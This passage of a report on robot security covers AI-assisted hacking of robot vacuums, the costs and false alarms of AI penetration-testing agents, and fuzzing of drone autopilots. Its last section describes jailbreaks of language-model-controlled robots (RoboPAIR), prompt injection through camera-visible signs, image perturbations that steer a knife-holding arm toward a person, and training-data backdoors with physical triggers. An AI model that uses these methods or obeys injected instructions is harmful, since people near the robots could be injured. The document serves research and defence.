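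The experiment is more useful as a warning that an agent could run on a robot. A humanoid in a factory has cameras, microphones and a connection to the local network, and the maker's cloud treats it as a trusted device. An attacker who controls one could use it to attack other computers without ever moving its arms.

### A vacuum cleaner and a games controller

In February 2026 Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer, accidentally reached thousands of robots while trying to steer his new DJI Romo vacuum cleaner with a PlayStation controller. According to Android Authority, he used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, to analyse DJI's app and work out how it communicated with the vacuums. He then wrote his own app and connected it with his vacuum's credentials, and other people's vacuums responded as well.

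Azdoufal accidentally gained access to thousands of DJI robot vacuums. He could steer them, watch through their cameras, listen through their microphones and see floor plans of strangers' homes. SlashGear's *Security Flaw Lets Tinkerer Accidentally Take Over An Army Of Robot Vacuums* puts the number of vacuums at 6,700, while Lichtenberg (2026), in *One man accidentally gained access to thousands of robot vacuums*, reports nearly 7,000 in 24 countries. TechSpot reports more than 10,000 DJI devices, perhaps because the company's power stations were exposed too.

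DJI's message server checked that a customer had logged in, but not whose devices that customer was allowed to follow (DroneXL, 2026). The Shark vacuums had a very similar flaw.

DJI told The Verge it had already been working on a fix. It released updates, but some weaknesses remained at the time, including a way to view video without the security PIN. SlashGear reports that Azdoufal told DJI about the flaw himself, while Popular Science's *Man accidentally gains control of 7,000 robot vacuums* says he told The Verge, which contacted the company. DJI reportedly paid him $30,000 but didn't make clear which discovery the payment was for.

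Any customer who wrote their own app could have stumbled on the flaw, so Azdoufal didn't need a probabilistic search. The AI tool did the tedious work of figuring out DJI's unpublished protocol. This case is better evidence that AI lowers the skill needed than the March study is in one respect, since Azdoufal had no security product to promote. But he was a software engineer, and we don't know how long he would have taken without the tool. The security expert Bruce Schneier blames the devices more than the tool, commenting in *Hacking a Robot Vacuum* (2026) that the internet of things is "horribly insecure, but we already knew that".

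### What an attempt costs

None of these cases gives a price per attempt. Better figures come from tests on ordinary software and computer networks.

DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran a contest called the AI Cyber Challenge from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked on widely used free software for about 143 hours without human help. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems found 54 of the 63 flaws the organisers planted and patched 43, at an average cost of about $152 per task.

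The contest slides in Trail of Bits' *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* define that figure as the cost of one successful task, which could be a proof that a flaw exists, a patch, a correct verdict on somebody else's report, or a bundle linking these. One flaw could therefore produce several successes. People have misread the figure as the average cost of finding and patching a flaw, as in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Pentagon Contest Develops AI Tools to Find and Patch Dangerous IT Flaws*.

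The slides put total spending at $359,000. DARPA also counted 18 real flaws that nobody had planted, and *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) later counted 25. Dividing the spending by the 54 planted flaws plus these 25 gives a cost of about $4,500 per distinct flaw, or 30 times the advertised figure. A single buyer might pay less, because the seven teams often found the same flaws and also spent money on repairs. But the figure leaves out the two years of work that went into building the systems.

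Lin and colleagues measured the cost of testing a more conventional target, a university network of about 8,000 computers. Ten professional testers and several AI agents, including ARTEMIS, looked for flaws in it. One version of ARTEMIS cost $18 an hour to run and produced six valid findings in ten hours, at about $30 each. A version with different models cost $59 an hour and produced nine, at about $66 each. The professionals received $2,000 each and averaged about seven valid findings, or roughly $290 per finding.

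The agents' prices exclude pay for the person who watched every run and could stop it. At $60 an hour, the rate Lin and colleagues give for a professional tester, including that pay brings the cost of each valid finding to about $130 with either version, still less than half the cost of a human's finding. According to *Shell or Nothing* (2025), a penetration test costs $10,000 to $20,000 on average. For $10,000, a robot maker could run the cheaper agent and pay someone to watch it for about 128 hours.

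Copying a known attack is even cheaper. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues cite a study in which language models built working exploits for published flaws at an average of $2.77 each. This lower cost matches Böhme and Falk's results on fuzzing.

None of these prices includes a robot. If each attempt requires a physical robot, damage can still cost far more than the agent, as in the earlier example with a $10,000 robot.

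### What agents find and what they get wrong

Language models find flaws that older tools miss. After the contest, Zhang and colleagues ran ordinary fuzzing, which found 34 of the 63 planted flaws. The contest systems found 22 of the other 29, mostly because of language models. The models could read the source code and write inputs that fit a complicated format or passed a check that random inputs almost never pass. This is the kind of better tool that Böhme and Falk's critics had in mind. In 15 of the 22 cases, however, the organisers had told the systems which part of the code had changed, which makers know but outside attackers often don't.

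On the university network, the better version of ARTEMIS came second overall, behind one of the ten professionals, on a score that rewarded difficult and serious findings. But the agents also raised many more false alarms than the professionals did.

| Tester | Findings reported | Valid | Share valid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten professionals together | 71 | 69 | 97% |
| ARTEMIS, several models | 11 | 9 | 82% |
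| ARTEMIS, GPT-5 only | 11 | 6 | 55% |
| Three runs of other agents | 19 | 12 | 63% |

In one false finding, ARTEMIS took a success code from the server as proof that it had logged in with a default password. The login had failed and the server was showing the login page again, which a person looking at the screen would have seen immediately. ARTEMIS made such mistakes even though it has a component meant to filter them out.

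ARTEMIS missed real flaws for a similar reason. Eight of the ten professionals found a way to take over a Windows machine through a web page with buttons and a live picture of the machine's screen. ARTEMIS, which works with text, reported a minor fault in the same page and moved on. But it broke into an old server that the professionals had given up on because their browsers would not open it. When the researchers picked four flaws it had missed and gave it hints, it found all four, so its main weakness was in identifying where to look.

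The professionals' 69 valid findings covered 49 different flaws, most of which appeared in only one or two people's reports. On a network this large, a defender who hires one good tester will therefore leave many flaws for an attacker to find.

The study has several limitations. The testers had ten hours, whereas a normal penetration test lasts one to two weeks. The university's staff knew about the test and allowed actions they would otherwise have blocked. With so few runs, the differences between agents could be partly due to chance.

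Scores on standard practice problems are a poor substitute for such trials. GPT-5 solved a similar share of one set of security puzzles inside ARTEMIS (48.6%) and inside an older agent (45.9%). On the live network, however, GPT-5 outscored half of the professionals when it ran inside ARTEMIS, but came last among the testers that found anything when it ran inside the older agent. *Shell or Nothing* also concludes that existing benchmarks overestimate how well agents do in real penetration tests.

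All these results come from models released in 2025, and newer ones are better. Zhang and colleagues describe early-2026 systems, such as Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, as strikingly good at finding and repairing flaws, but they say language models working alone still make things up and give different answers to the same question. Today's agents would probably find more on the same network, but these studies don't show whether a smaller share of their findings would be false.

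### Asking for a demonstration

The usual way to remove false findings is to require a working demonstration. The tester has to use the flaw to cause something anyone can observe, such as a crash, that wouldn't otherwise happen. Someone else then repeats the demonstration on a fresh copy of the program. If the program crashes again, the flaw exists, even if the model that found it is unreliable.

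In the contest, teams that relied on a language model's opinion judged reports less accurately than teams that relied on demonstrated flaws. The organisers sent the teams 13 reports of supposed flaws, eight of them valid, and asked for a verdict on each. Two teams that let a language model judge the reports got ten and nine right, while calling every report valid would have got eight right. Two other teams approved a report mainly when it matched a flaw they had already demonstrated. They made no mistakes, but one team submitted only seven verdicts and the other a single verdict.

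Accepting only findings that are backed by a working demonstration can also exclude real flaws. One planted flaw crashed the program only on the second run. The organisers ran each demonstration 100 times by default, but some of the teams' systems ran the one for this flaw once, got no crash and discarded it.

Repairs are harder to check than flaws. Zhang and colleagues had two agents using a model from early 2025 write patches for the planted flaws. Among the patches that passed every automatic check, experts judged 38% of one agent's and 46% of the other's to be wrong. Many of the wrong patches stopped the crash without removing its cause, and others changed what the program did in ways that no test covered. Checking each agent's patches took a week of expert work. The two leading teams in the contest itself did better, with about 16% and 21% of their patches wrong. A bad patch in a humanoid's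 motion controller might pass all the software tests and still make the robot stumble, so a maker can't rely on an agent to repair flaws as fast as it finds them.

People who submit unchecked findings leave the checking to whoever receives them. Air & Space Forces Magazine mentions security experts' concern about a growing number of low-quality reports. About a third of the findings from all the agents on the university network were invalid. If maintainers of free software receive 30 reports of that quality and spend two hours on each, they lose 20 hours to flaws that don't exist, while the senders may have paid only a few dollars per report. Attackers who use the same agent have to sort out its false findings themselves.

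Maintainers may welcome AI reports when the senders do this work. After the contest, DARPA offered the finalists up to $200,000 each to find and fix flaws in important free software, and tracked how the teams dealt with the software's maintainers. The teams had found 83 flaws by March 2026, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

### Demonstrations on a machine that moves

Demonstrating a flaw is slower and more expensive on a robot than on a program because the robot may need to be reset or may break, sometimes permanently. The March 2026 testers sent harmless data to the window cleaner's update service, which accepted it without checking a signature. They did not install an altered program, which could have ruined the robot. They therefore showed that the signature check is missing, but not that the robot would run an attacker's software.

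Flaws that cause a failure only some of the time are especially hard to confirm. If a bad message makes a humanoid fall in one attempt out of five, a tester who repeats the attempt once will wrongly reject the finding 80% of the time. Repeating it ten times reduces this to about 11%, but the robot will fall twice on average, and each fall may cause damage that changes the next result.

A person supervising an AI agent has less control when the agent is testing a robot than when it is testing a computer network. Lin and colleagues could stop the agent ARTEMIS by ending its program, shutting down its computer or cutting its connection. These steps might not stop a robot that is already carrying out the agent's last command, so the tester needs a separate way to stop the robot. For a walking robot, the tester also needs a hoist or something similar to catch it if it falls.

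Demonstrating a flaw that affects a whole fleet may involve other people's machines. The agent confirmed that it could send commands to any of the 267 Hookii mowers, but the testers don't report moving one that belonged to a stranger. Moving one would have been reckless, since they couldn't see whether anyone was near it.

For these reasons, testers are least likely to demonstrate the most dangerous flaws. One of the two unconfirmed findings on the exoskeleton is that the app may convert numbers incorrectly, which might reverse a motor. Nobody should test that on a person's legs. A maker that accepts only fully demonstrated findings will reject this one but accept a report that the window cleaner's app is easy to read.

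It makes more sense to base the amount of checking on the harm a flaw could cause. If a check costs $1,000 and the flaw could cause a $5 million injury, the check is worthwhile even if the chance that the flaw is real is only one in 5,000. The engineer can also check in stages, sending the bad value first to a copy of the controller's software, then to a motor clamped to a bench, and only then to a complete exoskeleton on a dummy. If the software copy rejects the value, the later stages are unnecessary.

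## Simulation experiments: automated search for dangerous behaviour

A simulated robot can crash thousands of times without breaking anything, so researchers can search for dangerous behaviour far more thoroughly in simulation than on a real robot. Most published searches concern drones, largely because anyone can download ArduPilot and PX4, the two most popular free autopilot programs, and run them in a simulator.

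### How a robot fuzzer works

An ordinary fuzzer mostly watches for crashes. A robot can do something dangerous while its software runs perfectly well, so a robot fuzzer also has to watch how the simulated machine moves. It repeats four steps:

1. Choose an input, such as a command, a setting, a sensor reading or a gust of wind.
2. Run the simulated robot with that input and record what it does.
3. Apply the oracle, for example "the robot left its permitted area".
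4. If the robot did not fail, measure how close it came, keep the inputs that brought it closest, and change them slightly for the next run.

The last step is easy when the oracle is a boundary, because the fuzzer can measure the distance to it. Many rules have yes-or-no conditions, however, and these give no such distance. *PGFuzz* (2021) handles them by scoring each condition separately. One ArduPilot rule lets a drone open its parachute only if its motors are running and it is not flipping, climbing or below a minimum height. The drone breaks the rule when

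min(P₁, max(P₂, P₃, P₄, P₅)) > 0

P₁ is 1 if the parachute is open and −1 if it is closed. The other four scores are positive when, respectively, the motors are off, the drone is flipping, it is climbing, and it is too low. In the paper's example, the minimum height is 100 metres and the drone starts just below it. The fuzzer tries random inputs and reuses those that raise one of the scores, such as a wind that makes the drone climb. An order to open the parachute has no effect at first because the drone is too low. Above 100 metres, the same order works even though the drone is still climbing, because the autopilot checks only the height. The formula then gives 0.02.

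Such guidance makes the search much more effective. With it, the fuzzer found 156 flaws in three autopilots in about 48 hours. Random changes to all the inputs found 36, all numerical errors that crashed the software. *Securing Autonomous Service Robots through Fuzzing, Detection, and Mitigation* (2020) compares three ways of forging a robot's distance readings to make it hit an obstacle. A guided search succeeded in all 30 trials and a random search in 5. A general-purpose fuzzer never succeeded, because the robot rejected its implausible readings.

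Ordinary fuzzers use code coverage, the share of a program's code that the tests have run, to guide their search. *RoboFuzz* (Kim and Kim, 2022) found this a poor guide for robots. Coverage of the PX4 drone software reached 21% within ten minutes and hardly grew in the rest of a 12-hour run, although the drone kept behaving in new ways. RoboFuzz therefore looks for signs of trouble, such as disagreement between two motion sensors. With this guidance it triggered one violation nine times in 12 hours, compared with twice without it. A later fuzzer, described in *Enhancing ROS System Fuzzing through Callback Tracing* (2024), covered 2.56 times as much code as RoboFuzz, but we can't conclude from that alone that it finds more dangerous behaviour.

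### From single settings to whole missions

RVFuzzer, released in 2019, varied an autopilot's settings and the wind, and checked for unstable flight. It found the limits of each setting's safe range by binary search, which assumes that any value between two safe ones is also safe. *PGFuzz* gives a counterexample, a setting that is harmless at zero and at its default but can crash the drone at a tiny value in between. PGFuzz also varied pilots' commands and more outside conditions, such as the loss of satellite signals. RoboFuzz extended the search to other robots and to ROS 2 itself. Thirteen of the 30 flaws RoboFuzz found were in the inner layers of ROS 2, so they could affect many different machines.

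The newer tools use more knowledge of the software. *ADGFUZZ* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) analyses an autopilot's source code to find settings that feed into the same calculation, then varies those settings together. In one case, two settings, each within its documented range, together made a simulated drone lose thrust and crash, though neither did so alone. *ConTest* uses mathematical models of how a vehicle should respond to its controls to choose inputs and recognise failures.

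Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, tested what happens when a human pilot takes over a drone at different moments during take-off. The drone failed in all 20 runs if the pilot intervened within a second, in 65% of runs if he waited between one and five seconds, and in none if he waited longer. Between one and five seconds, failure depended entirely on which mode the autopilot was in when the pilot took over.

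Researchers have also used language models to search for flaws. In *Mission (Im)Possible*, Liang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave four models the complete source files for part of PX4, and all four missed a known flaw. When the researchers supplied only the relevant fragments, the strongest model, GPT-5.4, found it in all three attempts. The flaw makes a drone steer towards an old target while checking its arrival against a new one, so the drone can circle indefinitely. Their full system uses one agent to propose flaws, another to write and run a simulated test for each, and a third to read the flight log and judge whether the flaw is real. After checking the results by hand, the researchers counted 105 previously unknown flaws in PX4 and ArduPilot.

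The totals look impressive, but developers have accepted very different shares of them.

| Tool | Software tested | Flaws reported | Accepted by developers | Findings to discount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RVFuzzer, 2019 | ArduPilot, PX4 | 89 | 8 of the 87 still open (9%) | 2 already repaired |
| *PGFuzz*, 2021 | ArduPilot, PX4, Paparazzi | 156 | 106 (68%) | 11 harmless |
| RoboFuzz, 2022 | ROS 2 and four robot systems | 30 | 25 (83%) | None, by its makers' count |
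| ADGFUZZ, 2026 | ArduPilot | 87 | 16 (18%) | 42 possible only in the simulator |
| *ConTest* | ArduPilot, PX4 | 253 | 54 | 195 not new |

Findings that developers haven't acknowledged may still be real, because the developers may not have examined them when the researchers published. The makers of Paparazzi, a third free autopilot, had acknowledged none of the 17 flaws reported to them by then. Developers also don't fix every flaw they acknowledge, so a high share of acknowledged findings doesn't show that the machines became safer. The developers acknowledged 106 of PGFuzz's flaws but had patched only 9 and planned to patch another 26. The remaining 71 were crashes that occur when someone gives ArduPilot a value outside its documented range. Its developers replied that users are responsible for choosing sensible values, and that checking every setting might use up the limited memory on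 the drone's controller.

The tools also find different flaws. *PGFuzz* reports that RVFuzzer could have found only 28 of the 156 flaws that PGFuzz found, and Wang and colleagues say that PGFuzz could have found only 8 of their 87. The newer tool's developers made each comparison, and the tools look for different kinds of failure. Still, a manufacturer that runs one fuzzer until it finds nothing more may miss many flaws that an attacker could find with another.

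Wang and colleagues ran each experiment for 24 hours on a single virtual machine, and found flaws fastest in the first hour, as one would expect if the easy ones come first. If a robot has freely available software and a working simulator, both attackers and makers can therefore test it with little time or equipment. To do the same to a closed product such as the Unitree G1, an attacker first has to extract its software and build something to run it in.

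### What counts as a failure

A fuzzer can only find failures that its oracle detects. ADGFUZZ has three oracles, which flag a failure when the vehicle hits the ground, when it moves away from its next waypoint for several seconds, or when its software stops sending its regular "still alive" message for two seconds. The second oracle can miss failures. If the wind pushes a drone off course but roughly towards its next waypoint, the distance keeps shrinking and the oracle flags nothing. Wang and colleagues reduced this problem by giving the drone a route with frequent turns. The same oracle could also raise a false alarm when a drone has to make a detour around a building.

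An oracle can even pass a run that should fail. A drone that completes its planned flight would usually pass a test, but it should fail if a pilot took control halfway and the drone was supposed to stop and hover. Chambers and colleagues therefore use a decision tree with a third outcome, "invalid", for runs in which the situation they wanted to test never arose. Without it, a tester might count such a run as a pass. Building such a tree takes a lot of time and expert knowledge. For RoboFuzz, someone with a college-level knowledge of robotics needed an average of two weeks to study each system and write its oracles.

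Kim and Kim report no false findings. They replayed every failure, and their oracles check definite statements, such as a speed limit in a manual. But the result partly reflects how they define a flaw. Several of the eight PX4 entries are mismatches between the program and its documentation, and in some of these the documentation is wrong. Such an error is real and worth fixing, but it may not be dangerous.

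*Before Autonomy Takes Control* (2026), a survey of robot testing, describes how testers can avoid writing rules by comparing two versions of the same software. If the versions react differently to the same input, at least one may be wrong, but this won't reveal a mistake that both share. Liang and colleagues have a language model judge whether each flight log shows the flaw it is supposed to show. This lets them look for flaws that fit no general rule, but the model can make things up as easily as the agent that proposed the flaw, so the final check by people matters.

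An overloaded test computer can cause false findings. *Robo-SWE* (2026) tested known-good repairs to robot software with 14 tasks running at once on 12 processor cores. The correct repair failed in 15 of the ROS 2 tasks, but 11 of those passed when the computer was less busy. A fuzzer that runs many simulations on one machine could produce the same kind of false failure, especially if its oracle requires a message to arrive within two seconds.

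### From the simulator to the machine

Wang and colleagues tested their 87 reported flaws on a real quadcopter, a fixed-wing aircraft and a ground vehicle, and reproduced 45. The other 42 cannot occur on a real vehicle because they depend on settings that exist only in the simulator, such as one that switches on a simulated precision-landing device. Wang and colleagues argue that these flaws may still point to weak logic that somebody will reuse elsewhere.

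The failures that did not carry over involved inputs that a real vehicle doesn't have, which a tester can filter out in advance. *PGFuzz* excludes some of these inputs, including one that switches off the simulated engine. Wang and colleagues were looking for software mistakes, which should behave much the same on real hardware. But their simulator doesn't accurately reproduce sensor noise, motor faults or electrical problems, so it may miss failures that involve these, and replaying simulated failures can't show how many.

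Two other projects also checked their results on hardware. Chambers and colleagues confirmed outcomes with physical drones in the field. *IMUFUZZER* (2025), which searches for false motion-sensor signals that disrupt a flight, found 23 successful attacks in simulation and used physical experiments to show that such attacks are feasible. These attacks require interfering with the sensor itself, which is harder than sending a message.

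RoboFuzz can run a real robot and its simulated copy side by side, send both the same messages, and treat a clear difference between them as a possible flaw. This exposed mistakes in both simulated and real robots. The model of a robot arm allowed postures that the real arm can't reach. TurtleBot3, a small wheeled robot, accepted a command to drive at its documented top speed but didn't move, because the command exceeded the motor's limit by about half a percent. Its simulated copy had a different top speed, so a tester who relied on the simulator would have missed the failure.

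Running the real robots was slow. Somebody had to restart them and carry them back to the starting position, and Kim and Kim flew only on clear, windless days, in sessions of about half an hour. Choosing such days kept the weather from skewing the comparison, but it also meant the tests could not find failures that occur only in wind.

Simulators can have flaws too, so if a simulated car drives through a wall, the fault may be in the simulator rather than the driving software. Kim, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *DriveFuzz*, found 30 flaws in two driverless-car systems and three more in the simulator they were using.

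Some failures are physically possible but need an attacker who already has considerable access. Most of the autopilot flaws require someone to change the vehicle's settings, and Wang and colleagues admit that an attacker who can do that could simply order a drone to land or switch off its motors. They reply that operators would quickly notice such orders, while a slightly wrong setting looks like an ordinary mistake. The flaws are therefore useful for a stealthy attack but, unlike the window cleaner's missing Bluetooth authentication, they don't give an outsider a way in.

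Researchers also build digital twins, simulated copies of particular machines. *EAST* (2026) proposes injecting faults into these twins to test the safety of embodied AI. Hacking contests, such as the one at the DEF CON 34 conference, use twins for practice, so contestants can learn to attack a robot without injuring anyone or paying for repairs. A winning entry proves only that the twin has a flaw, and someone still has to repeat the attack on the real machine.

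### The likeliest way to fail

A fuzzer may report a drone crash that requires a gust stronger than any on record. Adaptive stress testing, which engineers developed for aircraft collision-avoidance systems, avoids this by searching for the most probable path to a failure. The tester first assigns a probability to every disturbance, such as each gust or sensor error. A learning program then chooses one disturbance after another. It receives a reward if the robot fails, minus a penalty for each unlikely choice. If the disturbances are x₁ to x_T, the program looks for a failure with the highest value of

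log p(x₁) + log p(x₂) + … + log p(x_T)

which is the same as the highest probability for the whole sequence, if each probability takes account of what came before.

Suppose either one enormous gust or three moderate gusts in a row can push a drone out of its permitted area. The enormous gust occurs once in a billion flights. Each moderate gust has a probability of one in 100, so three in a row have a probability of one in a million. Adaptive stress testing should report the three-gust path because it is more likely, and an engineer should fix it first.

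The most likely path to failure doesn't give the total failure rate. If the same drone could also fail in 10,000 other ways, each with a probability of one in a billion, these would together cause ten times as many failures as the three gusts. The search can also miss the most likely path and return a less likely one.

A security tester could use the same method with a different penalty. An attacker doesn't care how often three gusts occur in nature if he can produce the same effect with false sensor readings. If the penalty were the effort each step takes him, the program would look for the easiest attack instead of the most likely accident. The tester would have to guess how much effort each step takes, but that may be easier than guessing how often somebody will attack.

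### Estimating a failure rate from rigged tests

To estimate how often a robot fails, a tester can't simply count the failures that a fuzzer finds, because the fuzzer looks for trouble. Importance sampling corrects for this. The tester makes dangerous conditions more common than they really are, and then gives each failure a weight that reverses the exaggeration:

estimated failure rate = (1/n) × the sum, over all failed runs, of P(x)/Q(x)

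Here n is the number of runs, P(x) is the probability of the conditions x in real life, and Q(x) is their probability in the test.

Suppose a drone meets a violent gust on one flight in 10,000, crashes in 5% of those flights, and never crashes otherwise. The true crash rate is five in a million. With ordinary simulated flights, a tester would need about 20 million to see 100 crashes. If the tester puts the gust in half of the flights, 4,000 flights should produce 2,000 gusts and 100 crashes. Each crash has a weight of 0.0001/0.5, or 0.0002, so the estimated crash rate is 100 × 0.0002/4,000, which is also five in a million. This gives about the same precision with one five-thousandth as many flights.

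The method depends on knowing P. If violent gusts really occur on one flight in 1,000, the true rate is ten times the estimate, and further simulation won't reveal the mistake. The estimate is also sensitive to unexpected failures. A single crash in calm weather would have a weight of about 2 and would raise the estimate from five in a million to about 505 in a million. If such crashes were possible but the tester happened to see none in his 2,000 calm flights, he would report a low estimate with too much confidence.

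A 2023 study in *Nature* applied this idea to driverless cars. The researchers trained the simulated drivers around the car under test to make dangerous moves at critical moments, and left uneventful moments out of the training. The results were then weighted to match ordinary traffic. The researchers also drove a real car on test tracks among virtual vehicles, and reported that the method was 1,000 to 100,000 times as fast as ordinary testing.

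Researchers now also search automatically for failures in robots that run on VLA models. *FATE-VLA* (2026), for example, generates tests for such models and cites adaptive stress testing. Estimating how often these failures will occur in use will be harder than it was for cars, because traffic researchers can record how often drivers brake or cut in, but there is no comparable record of the objects, rooms and instructions that a household robot will meet.

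### Three million uneventful runs

If a robot never fails in testing, its failure rate could still be above zero. By the repeated-attempts formula, the chance of n failure-free runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the true failure rate. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below p, the tester needs enough runs to make that chance 5% or less. For small p, this gives

n ≈ 3/p

Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the natural logarithm of 20 is almost 3. To claim a failure rate below one in a million, a maker therefore needs about 3 million runs without a failure. If the robot fails once, the maker needs about 4.7 million runs in total.

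At ten minutes per run, one real robot would need 57 years of continuous testing. A thousand simulated copies that each take a minute per run would finish the same runs in 50 hours. Only simulation makes such a claim practical, but the claim then applies to the simulated robot and, strictly, only to the version tested. A software update could make it obsolete.

An attacker needs only one failure that he can cause on the real machine, and he can stop searching when he finds it, even if none of these runs is representative. This is the strongest support simulation offers for the claim that attackers have the easier task. A maker that only wants something to repair can also stop at the first failure, but it can't infer how safe the robot is from one failure, or from a week of fuzzing that finds none.

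Even a correct failure rate is a poor guide to the risk of attack, because it is an average over the conditions the robot normally meets, and an attacker can choose the conditions. Suppose a motor controller accepts a 32-bit number, which has about 4.3 billion possible values, and exactly one of them makes the robot fall. If the values arrive at random, the failure rate is one in 4.3 billion, and 3 million random tests have only a 0.07% chance of finding the flaw. The maker could truthfully claim a failure rate below one in a million, but an attacker who finds that value by reading the code can make the robot fall every time.

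The experiment with forged distance readings shows a milder version of the same problem. A maker that tested the service robot only with random readings would have concluded that an attack works about one time in six, but the guided search worked every time. For security, a maker could instead report how long its best guided search ran before the robot first failed, and which inputs the search could change.

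## Laboratory attacks on robots run by language and vision models

The simulation experiments fed false numbers to ordinary control software. When a robot runs on a language model or a VLA model, an attacker can also use words and pictures, because these are the model's normal input. The attacker may not have to break into the robot's computer.

### Why a model can take orders from strangers

A conventional robot accepts only a fixed list of commands, while a robot run by a language model accepts any sentence, which the model turns into a plan or code. Developers train the model on examples to refuse harmful requests, but a request that looks different enough from those examples may get through. Security researchers call this a jailbreak.

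Someone other than the person giving a robot orders can attack it by planting instructions in other material its model receives, which is known as prompt injection. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) lists several sources of such material, including signs in view of the camera, overheard speech, web pages and messages from other agents. The model receives these words together with the owner's request and can't reliably distinguish which ones are orders.

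Images that contain no text can also mislead a VLA model. An attacker who knows the model's weights can calculate small changes to a camera image's pixels that make the robot move differently. Someone who supplies training examples can plant a backdoor, so that the robot works normally until a trigger appears, such as a certain word or object.

### RoboPAIR: an automatic search for harmful instructions

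The best-known early experiment is RoboPAIR, a program that searches for jailbreaks automatically. *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots* (2024) describes the method it was developed from. One language model proposes an instruction, the target model responds, and a third model scores the response from one (harmless) to ten (a complete jailbreak). The first model uses the score to revise its instruction. A robot fuzzer works similarly, except that it measures how close the machine came to failing.

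A harmful answer is no use to the attacker if the robot can't act on it. RoboPAIR therefore gives the attacking model a description of the commands the robot accepts, and adds a judge that checks whether the robot could physically do what the attacker wants.

Choi reports in *It's Surprisingly Easy to Jailbreak LLM-Driven Robots* that the program needed only days to reach a 100% success rate on all three systems tested. With the Unitree Go2 robot dog, the researchers could only send prompts and read the responses. They could see part of the code of the Jackal, a wheeled robot, and all the code of Dolphins, a simulated self-driving car. They informed the manufacturers before publishing.

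The 100% figure comes from a search that can retry after a failure, so it doesn't mean every instruction worked. *Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey, criticizes such methods for needing a lot of computing and considerable access to the target. The Go2 result is good evidence against the second criticism, since the researchers could access that robot's model only by talking to it.

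Barez found the same weakness in more recent tests. The robots' models refused blunt orders to hurt someone but accepted similar requests when they were disguised. In one trial, a robot dog picked out crowds as good places for a bomb. No owner would want a robot to choose such a location, though doing so is far less than carrying a bomb there and setting it off.

A jailbreak leaves the model itself unchanged, so the robot goes on working normally for everyone else.

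### ANNIE: small changes to the camera image

In *ANNIE*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2025) criticize many studies for counting any failed task as a safety problem, even if the robot only stalls. They counted an attack as successful only if the robot violated a physical limit, based on an international specification for robots that work beside people. In the most serious scenes, the attack had to make a robot with a sharp tool come too close to a person. In others, it had to make the robot move an object too fast, let go of it at the wrong time, or hit something it should have avoided.

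The attacker knows everything about the VLA model and can alter its camera images, for example on the network between the robot and a cloud server. The attack therefore requires access to a system the robot depends on, such as that network, but not to the robot's own computer.

Researchers attacked two models, Baku and ACT, in nine simulated scenes, with 20 test runs per scene. The attack succeeded in about 66% of runs on Baku and 50% on ACT, with results for single scenes ranging from 10% to 100%. The results table doesn't include runs without an attack, so we can't tell how often the robots would have broken the limits anyway. The paper's introduction gives a 52% success rate for the most serious scenes, but the table's figures for those scenes average 72%.

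The robots often failed at their intended tasks while under attack. In 10 of the 18 combinations of model and scene, the success rate at the intended task changed by 100%, which presumably means the robot never finished it. An owner would notice this failure, but possibly too late.

For the hardware test, Huang and colleagues altered recorded camera images of a robot arm cutting an apple, then replayed the resulting movements on the arm. In 4 of 10 trials, the arm pointed its knife at a nearby person and moved towards them. With so few trials, the true rate could be from about 12% to 74%. Because the arm was replaying movements, the test also doesn't show whether the attack would keep working as the arm's motion changed the camera's view.

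The attack depended heavily on knowing the model. It succeeded 50% of the time when Huang and colleagues prepared it on ACT itself, but only 10% of the time when they prepared it on a substitute model and then tried it on ACT. Pushing the arm in random directions, in the tests with full knowledge of ACT, succeeded at least as often as the attack prepared on the substitute. They also needed about 240 demonstrations to prepare the attack for each scene, and it worked poorly on new tasks.

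### GoBA: a trigger hidden in the training data

In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume an attacker who does not tamper with the model directly, but adds demonstrations to a public dataset that someone else then uses to train a robot. In each added demonstration, the robot moves an extra object on the table instead of following the instruction.

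The GoBA attack used a box with a toxic-material label as the trigger. Tampered demonstrations made up 10% of the training data, or five or six for every 50 normal ones. An attack counted as a full success only if the robot picked up the box and put it on the right-hand side of the work surface.

In simulation, the models π0 and OpenVLA did this in 97.0% and 58.4% of runs, respectively, averaged over four groups of ten tasks. Zhou and colleagues ran each evaluation three times. In another 37% of OpenVLA's runs, the robot touched or picked up the box but didn't put it in the right place. The Robot Report's *The Missing Layer in Robot Safety Assurance* (2026), an article sponsored by VicOne, quotes the 97% but omits the figure for OpenVLA.

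When the box was absent, both models did their normal tasks about as well as before, or slightly better, so a buyer who tested the robot on those tasks would find nothing wrong.

An earlier attack, *BadVLA* (2025), required access to the model's internals and only made the robot fail. In the simulated example in *TMT* (2026), the arm moves away from the objects it should pick up. GoBA needs less access and gives the attacker more control, but its main results come from simulation. On a real robot, poor lighting or an unusual camera angle could hide the trigger. *AttackVLA* (2025) reports high success rates for a planted sequence of actions on a real robot arm, which is some evidence that backdoors can also work on physical robots.

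Many VLA models plan a block of several movements and carry it out without checking the camera in between. In *SilentDrift*, Xu, Shang and colleagues use a backdoor to exploit this, introducing small deviations at each step that add up over the block.

### MuTRAP: a trigger word for the planner

Some robots use a language model only to write a list of steps, which other software carries out. Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues attacked this kind of planner in *MuTRAP* (2025), presented at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The attacker can't change the large model, which stays on a server, but he tampers with a small add-on that adapts it to household tasks. He does this by controlling the add-on's training or by supplying the data. Later, he has to get a trigger word into an instruction to the robot.

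Al Nahian and colleagues tested seven language models on household tasks, with two trigger words each. They measured success by whether the harmful steps appeared in the written plan, and the rates ranged from 97.3% to 100%. The harmful plan was to find a knife, pick it up and cut a hand. A plan with only the first two steps scored two-thirds, although those steps are also part of making a salad. This partial credit makes little difference here, because even at 97.3%, at least 92% of the plans must have contained all three steps.

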